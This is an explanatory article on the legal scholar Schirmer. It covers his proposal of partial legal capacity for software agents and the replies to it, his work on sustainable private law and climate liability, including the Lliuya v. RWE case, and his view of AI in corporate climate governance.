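Other scholars besides Schirmer have proposed partial legal capacity. Gruber, in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, also works with intermediate stages of legal capacity, and the best-known version comes from the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2019), a Verfassungsblog post based on a longer 2018 article, Teubner calls it an untenable fiction to attribute an autonomous program's declarations to its operator.

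Teubner and Schirmer agree that a program can act as an agent with partial capacity, but they argue for it differently. Schirmer starts from a status in German law and adds capacities as a function requires. Teubner draws on sociological systems theory, in which an organisation is a chain of communications rather than a group of people, and a program can become a social actor in a similar way. His legal threshold is decision-making under uncertainty. A program acts autonomously if it must choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria and its programmer cannot explain or predict the choice, only correct it afterwards.

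Teubner also goes further than Schirmer's servant model. When humans and programs work together so closely that their contributions cannot be separated, he would attribute the acts to the human-machine association as a whole. When many programs interact and no individual actor can be identified, he would have the law create a pool whose members share the liability.

The legal theorist Marietta Auer replied on the same day, 30 September 2019. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, she argues that partial capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for addressing the risks Teubner identifies (Auer, 2019). She criticizes Teubner, not Schirmer, but several of her points apply to both.

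Auer denies that an entity must have legal capacity because it communicates, and says that the same reasoning would apply to ecosystems and communities of plants and animals. If lawyers are to extend legal capacity, she would rather they begin with forests and ponds. Her argument also weakens the test in Schirmer's JZ article, though less severely, because he uses the ability to communicate only to decide whether a system is eligible, and uses its function to decide which capacities it receives.

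Auer's argument about agency is harder to answer. She says the rules on agents without authority exist because an agent's interests may differ from the principal's, and the threat of personal liability discourages the agent from exceeding the authority. A program does not respond to that threat. If the bakery does not want to pay more than €400, it should program the limit properly. Teubner had argued that the Federal Court of Justice no longer requires real awareness of making a binding declaration, only behaviour that others may understand as one, and that a program can follow such a norm. Auer considers this circular because the analogy with an agent requires the program to make a declaration of its own, and Teubner uses the analogy to show that it does.

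They also disagree about who should bear a loss when nobody is at fault. Under § 278 BGB, a debtor is liable for the fault of people it uses to perform a contract. Teubner argues that a business should not escape this liability by giving a human employee's task to software. Auer considers compensation the exception in private law and thinks most accidental losses should stay with the person who suffers them. Teubner's argument is stronger where software simply replaces an employee, because the customer would otherwise lose protection through the other side's staffing decision. But § 278 requires fault, and deciding when a program has been careless is no easier than deciding when a driving algorithm is defective.

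*Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019) followed on 2 October and examined Teubner's assumptions about agency and responsibility. Schirmer's post appeared the next day. He answered the question in Teubner's title with his own title, "Digitale Rechtssubjekte? Ja, aber nur teilweise" ("Digital legal subjects? Yes, but only partly").

### Accidents and European law

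Outside contracts, Wagner defends the ordinary rules. He argues that an electronic person would shield manufacturers and users from liability, just as a company shields its shareholders, and so remove their reason to take care. Compulsory insurance would help victims only up to the insured sum. He allows one exception, for robots that users assemble from separately sold hardware and software. A victim cannot be expected to find out which part failed, so an insured electronic person could give the victim a single party to claim against.

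Schirmer's proposal largely avoids the main objection, because treating a machine as a servant keeps its master liable and doesn't limit victims to a separate fund. But the rules on auxiliary persons are weaker in tort than in contract. Under § 831 BGB, an employer escapes liability for a helper by proving that it selected and supervised the helper carefully. If this rule applied to machines, a company that bought a well-tested robot and monitored it properly could refuse to compensate an injured passer-by. A victim without a claim against a vehicle keeper would then still depend on product liability, as Wagner recommends.

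The European Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic personality in October 2020, when it declared that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

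Hawighorst's 386-page *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) examines the conditions under which the law might recognise AI systems as electronic persons. Schirmer's claim for partial capacity was always more modest. In 2019 he wrote that partial capacity was far from certain to be the best solution and recommended it as a way to buy time, comparing it to "auf Sicht fahren", a German expression for driving only as fast as visibility allows.

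## What has Schirmer worked on since 2020, and where does AI come in?

Since 2020 Schirmer has worked mainly on sustainability, especially whether companies must pay for their part in climate change. In the publication list from Europa-Universität Viadrina, none of the ten journal articles he published up to 2020 has climate or sustainability in its title, but twelve of the next sixteen do. He returned to AI in 2023. Since 2025 he has mostly treated it as a climate issue too, asking what company boards should use it for and how that use affects the climate.

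In the preface to his habilitation book, Schirmer credits the climate physicist Anders Levermann with first prompting the work by persuading him that the shift to sustainability needs every discipline, including law.

### Can private law take in sustainability?

*Nachhaltiges Privatrecht* (Schirmer 2023) starts from the observation that German public lawyers were writing many books on sustainability while most private lawyers thought the subject was outside their field. The company lawyer Christine Windbichler, for example, had complained about loading the law with ethical and political concerns.

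Schirmer takes his definition of sustainability from the Brundtland report, which a United Nations commission published in 1987. Development is sustainable if it meets today's needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. For Schirmer this means securing basic needs such as food, shelter and health, and keeping the atmosphere, soils and waters able to support them.

Schirmer thinks a constitutional or EU-law duty to make private law sustainable would achieve little if private lawyers had no concepts for carrying it out. The book does not argue that such a duty exists. His view follows Gunther Teubner's theory of law as a social system, which also lies behind the proposal on software agents. On that theory, law can absorb outside ideas only by translating them into its own terms. Schirmer argues that in private law this means turning them into a claim by one party against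 another, a model he calls "responsive bipolarity".

A translation succeeds if there is a good reason to connect these two parties in particular and an existing rule can support the claim. It fails if a two-party dispute is too simple for the problem, or if a civil court is the wrong place for it. Schirmer draws these tests from older episodes in German law, such as the success of manufacturers' liability for dangerous products and the failure of claims for disturbing a marriage.

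According to European University Viadrina's *Research*, the wider project covers the core concepts of contract, tort and property. One of the book's two test cases is about a contract of sale. The other is about climate change and combines tort with the rights of property owners.

The sales case is based on a fire that killed more than 250 workers at a textile factory in Pakistan in September 2012. The factory supplied KiK, a German discount clothing chain. KiK had accepted responsibility for its suppliers' workers in a code of conduct and had announced fire precautions. A survivor and relatives of the dead sued KiK in Dortmund. Schirmer changes the plaintiff to a customer, König, who bought clothes made at the factory and wants to hold KiK to its commitments.

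König's clothes are flawless, so the first step is to show that the conditions under which they were made can count as a quality of the goods. Sales law also protects buyers' reasonable expectations, which a seller's public statements help to shape. To decide whether an average buyer would take KiK's promises seriously, Schirmer borrows a test from unfair competition law, which considers how an advertisement's target audience understands it. The promises must also have been able to influence the purchase.

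If König succeeds, repair or replacement will usually be impossible, because nobody can make the factory safe retroactively. König can return the clothes for a refund and may claim damages. Schirmer also considers compensation for "identity harm", roughly the harm of discovering that one's purchase supported something one rejects, and proposes a way to calculate it.

As the example shows, sales law can deal with working conditions abroad, but it may achieve little. A customer who paid €15 for a shirt gets €15 back, and the workers' families get nothing. Schirmer's argument depends on the pressure such claims would put on retailers, which have considerable influence over their suppliers, but a cautious retailer could respond by promising less.

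### The case against RWE

The other test case was still before the courts when the book came out. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, in the Peruvian Andes. The lake below the Palcaraju glacier, above the city, grew from about 2 million cubic metres in 1987 to 12 million in 2020 as the glacier melted. An avalanche into the lake could send a flood wave through the city. Lliuya strengthened his outer walls and added a second floor as a refuge, for about €12,800.

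In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that has burned coal for more than a century, for a share of the cost of protection equal to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He put that share at 0.38 per cent in the appeal. He could sue in Germany under German law because EU rules let victims of environmental damage choose the place where the polluter acted.

Lliuya relied on § 1004 BGB, which entitles owners to stop others from interfering with their property, and on the rules for people who do someone else's job without being asked. If RWE had a duty to remove the danger and Lliuya removed it instead, RWE would owe him its share of the cost. He therefore had to prove a threat to his house but did not have to prove actual damage.

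The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm (OLG Hamm) decided to hear evidence, which German civil courts do only if the claim would succeed on the plaintiff's version of the facts. On 28 May 2025 it too ruled against the plaintiff. Its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at less than 1 per cent, and expected no significant damage even then, so the court found no imminent threat. It allowed no further appeal.

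The court could have stopped after rejecting Lliuya's claim on the facts, but it spent some 60 of the judgment's 139 pages explaining why large emitters can in principle be liable under German private law. Four days later, Schirmer and Paul Grimm responded with *Success Without Victory* (2025) on Verfassungsblog. Schirmer had already used the phrase "erfolgreich gescheitert" ("successfully failed") for a German post on the ruling. He meant that Lliuya lost on the facts of one plot of land, but later plaintiffs can use the court's legal reasoning. A neighbour closer to the river might have won.

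Schirmer and Grimm also criticise the court's experts for leaving out rockfalls as a possible trigger and for projecting past ice avalanches into the future without adjusting for further warming. Lliuya's own expert had suggested a "climate factor", which the court's experts rejected because they lacked local data on permafrost. Schirmer and Grimm argue that the court should then have had the data collected.

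Climate activists also called the outcome a "successful failure", while RWE said the attempt to create a precedent had failed, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). The law firm Linklaters is more reserved than Schirmer. Its *Peruvian farmer's defeat against RWE* calls the reasoning bold but the practical effect "more measured", because the bar for claimants remains high. Schirmer and Grimm accept that German courts do not have to follow the Hamm ruling, but they expect many to be guided by it. The passages on liability carry less weight than they would in a judgment against RWE, because the result did not depend on them. Schirmer has defended climate liability in print since 2021, so he is not a neutral observer.

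### Causation and the duty to warn

Opponents of climate liability usually start by disputing causation, since almost everyone on Earth has contributed to climate change. Schirmer divides the causal chain into three links: RWE's emissions warmed the climate, the warming shrank the glacier, and the shrinking glacier raised the flood risk. For the second link, he relies on a team led by the climate scientist Rupert Stuart-Smith, which modelled the glacier with and without human-made warming. The team found it "virtually certain", meaning more than 99 per cent likely, that the glacier would not have retreated as it did without that warming.

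German courts ask whether the result would have occurred without the defendant's act. Schirmer says the risk would have been slightly lower without RWE's emissions, and that a small difference is enough. RWE then owes only its own share. By one estimate, it contributed 0.321 per cent of global warming, so its share of Lliuya's €12,800 would be about €41.

The law also excludes trivial causes. Schirmer and the Hamm court decide what is trivial by comparing each emitter with other emitters, not with the world total. RWE emits about eight million times as much a year as the average German, so holding it liable would not expose every motorist to a lawsuit. The but-for test is harder to satisfy, because Lliuya would have needed the same second floor if RWE had never existed. Schirmer's method assigns RWE a share of the risk and charges it the same share of the cost. That is defensible when many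 small contributions add up to one danger, but it is as much a choice about fairness as a finding of fact.

RWE's power stations had permits, and the company argued that lawful emissions cannot be wrongful. Schirmer and the court disagree. A permit under the EU emissions trading scheme shows that the operator can monitor and report its emissions, not that they are harmless. Private law may also require more care than public law does.

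Schirmer uses product liability to explain what RWE should have done. Building a coal-fired power station in 1900 was not a design fault, because there was no practical low-carbon alternative. But manufacturers must follow the science on their products and warn of dangers. He argues that by the mid-1960s the evidence was strong enough to trigger the duty to warn. In 1965 scientific advisers to the US president warned that rising carbon dioxide could have harmful effects. From then on RWE should have warned people living near glaciers and coasts, as well as its own electricity customers.

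This is the weakest part of the argument, because it is hard to picture how a utility in Essen would have reached households in Huaraz in 1965, or how many Germans would have used less electricity for their sake. Schirmer admits that the effect on consumption is speculative, but he relies on a presumption in product liability law that people follow adequate warnings. The company would therefore have to prove that people would not have followed them.

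### Are civil courts the right place?

Even if this doctrine is sound, courts may not be suited to applying it. Gerhard Wagner, who defends the ordinary liability rules for robots, also opposes liability for climate damage. He wrote in 2020 that a civil trial is designed for conflicts between two people and cannot do justice to the problem's complexity, its international dimension or the many interests involved. Wagner knew Schirmer's reply first-hand because he wrote the second examiner's report on Schirmer's habilitation thesis.

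Schirmer agrees that treaties and emissions trading would be better remedies, but they still have gaps. If parliament dislikes what the courts do in the meantime, it can change the law. He adds that civil judges regularly handle difficult expert evidence, and that German law has no equivalent of the American doctrine under which courts leave "political questions" to the other branches. He also thinks a lawsuit can start a public debate that leads to better rules, as earlier tort cases did.

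Wagner has the stronger argument on cost. Spending years in court over a claim worth about €41 is an inefficient way to pay for flood protection, and Schirmer concedes that liability by shares makes such litigation costly. His defence therefore depends on effects outside the courtroom, which are much harder to measure.

Judges have so far given the objection less weight than scholars have. In December 2025 a court in Zug, Switzerland, admitted a claim by four residents of an Indonesian island against the cement company Holcim. According to EAPIL's *Oxford Handbook of Climate Change and Private Law* (2026), the court rejected the argument that climate change is a matter for the legislature alone. Companies seem to have responded by changing their defences. LSE's *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (2026), an analysis of ten cases, traces a shift from broad objections of this kind to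 technical disputes about science and causation. These disputes are also difficult for plaintiffs. LSE's *Constructing the causal chain* (2026) lists standards of proof and uneven data among the remaining obstacles.

### AI for company boards

Schirmer's first piece on generative AI was "ChatGPT: (K)eine Zukunft für Kommentare?", a three-page note on whether legal commentaries have a future, published in the *JuristenZeitung* in 2023. German lawyers use commentaries daily. They go through a statute section by section and summarise the court rulings and scholarly opinions on each, so a program that writes summaries on request was an obvious challenge to them.

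By 2025 he had combined his two subjects. That year he published an article on whether AI could make business law more sustainable and an editorial calling for more "AI pragmatism" in corporate governance, the rules and practices by which companies are run. *AI and Corporate Climate Governance* (Schirmer 2025), a post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, sets out the idea in English. The full chapter appeared in April 2026 in *The Oxford Handbook of Climate Change and Private Law*, and ECGI lists it as chapter 44, "Artificial Intelligence".

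Schirmer criticises what he calls "AI enthusiasm". Many scholars argue that directors now have a duty to use the most advanced AI systems available. He objects that such a duty would increase AI use and with it demand for electricity, most of which still comes from fossil fuels. In May 2025 he put AI's share of annual greenhouse gas emissions at between 0.06 and 0.17 per cent, which is between the emissions of Jordan and Belgium. He expected AI's total emissions to keep growing despite rapid gains in efficiency.

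"Pragmatism" means that lawyers should take these emissions into account when they interpret company law, but boards may still use AI. Schirmer recommends it for climate reporting and planning, where companies must process large amounts of data. He cites studies in which AI models estimated emissions about 30 per cent more accurately than traditional tools, and at lower cost. Other models simulated cloud behaviour or glaciers up to 1,000 times faster than conventional climate models, which helps a company judge its exposure to physical risks. Investors and customers can use programs such as ClimateBERT, a language model for climate texts, to analyse long sustainability reports.

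When he wrote, he could point to two EU directives, on sustainability reporting and due diligence, that required many companies to do this work. The EU has since narrowed both and dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, so fewer boards now need the help.

German law allows his approach. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) describes AI as a support tool that boards may use but don't have to. Whether to use it is a business judgment, and the core tasks of management stay with people. A board could therefore use a small model to sort energy bills for its emissions report and choose not to run a large one on every routine memo.

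It is less clear how much the climate argument should count in such decisions. One company's use of AI adds very little to global emissions, and under Schirmer's own test for climate liability, a contribution that small would be trivial. The argument is stronger against a general duty to use AI, which would affect thousands of companies, than as a guide for a single board.

### Rights for nature

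Schirmer has also returned to the question of who can hold rights, this time considering nature. In November 2024 he and two co-authors commented on the Erfurt regional court's reliance on rights of nature in litigation over diesel cars. Their title, "Naturrechte mit der Brechstange" ("Rights of nature with a crowbar"), suggests that they thought the court's reasoning was forced. On 28 May 2025, the day of the Hamm ruling, Schirmer gave a talk in Vienna titled "Eigenrechte für Natur und KI?" ("Rights of their own for nature and AI?"), which pairs nature with AI, as Marietta Auer's reply to Teubner did.
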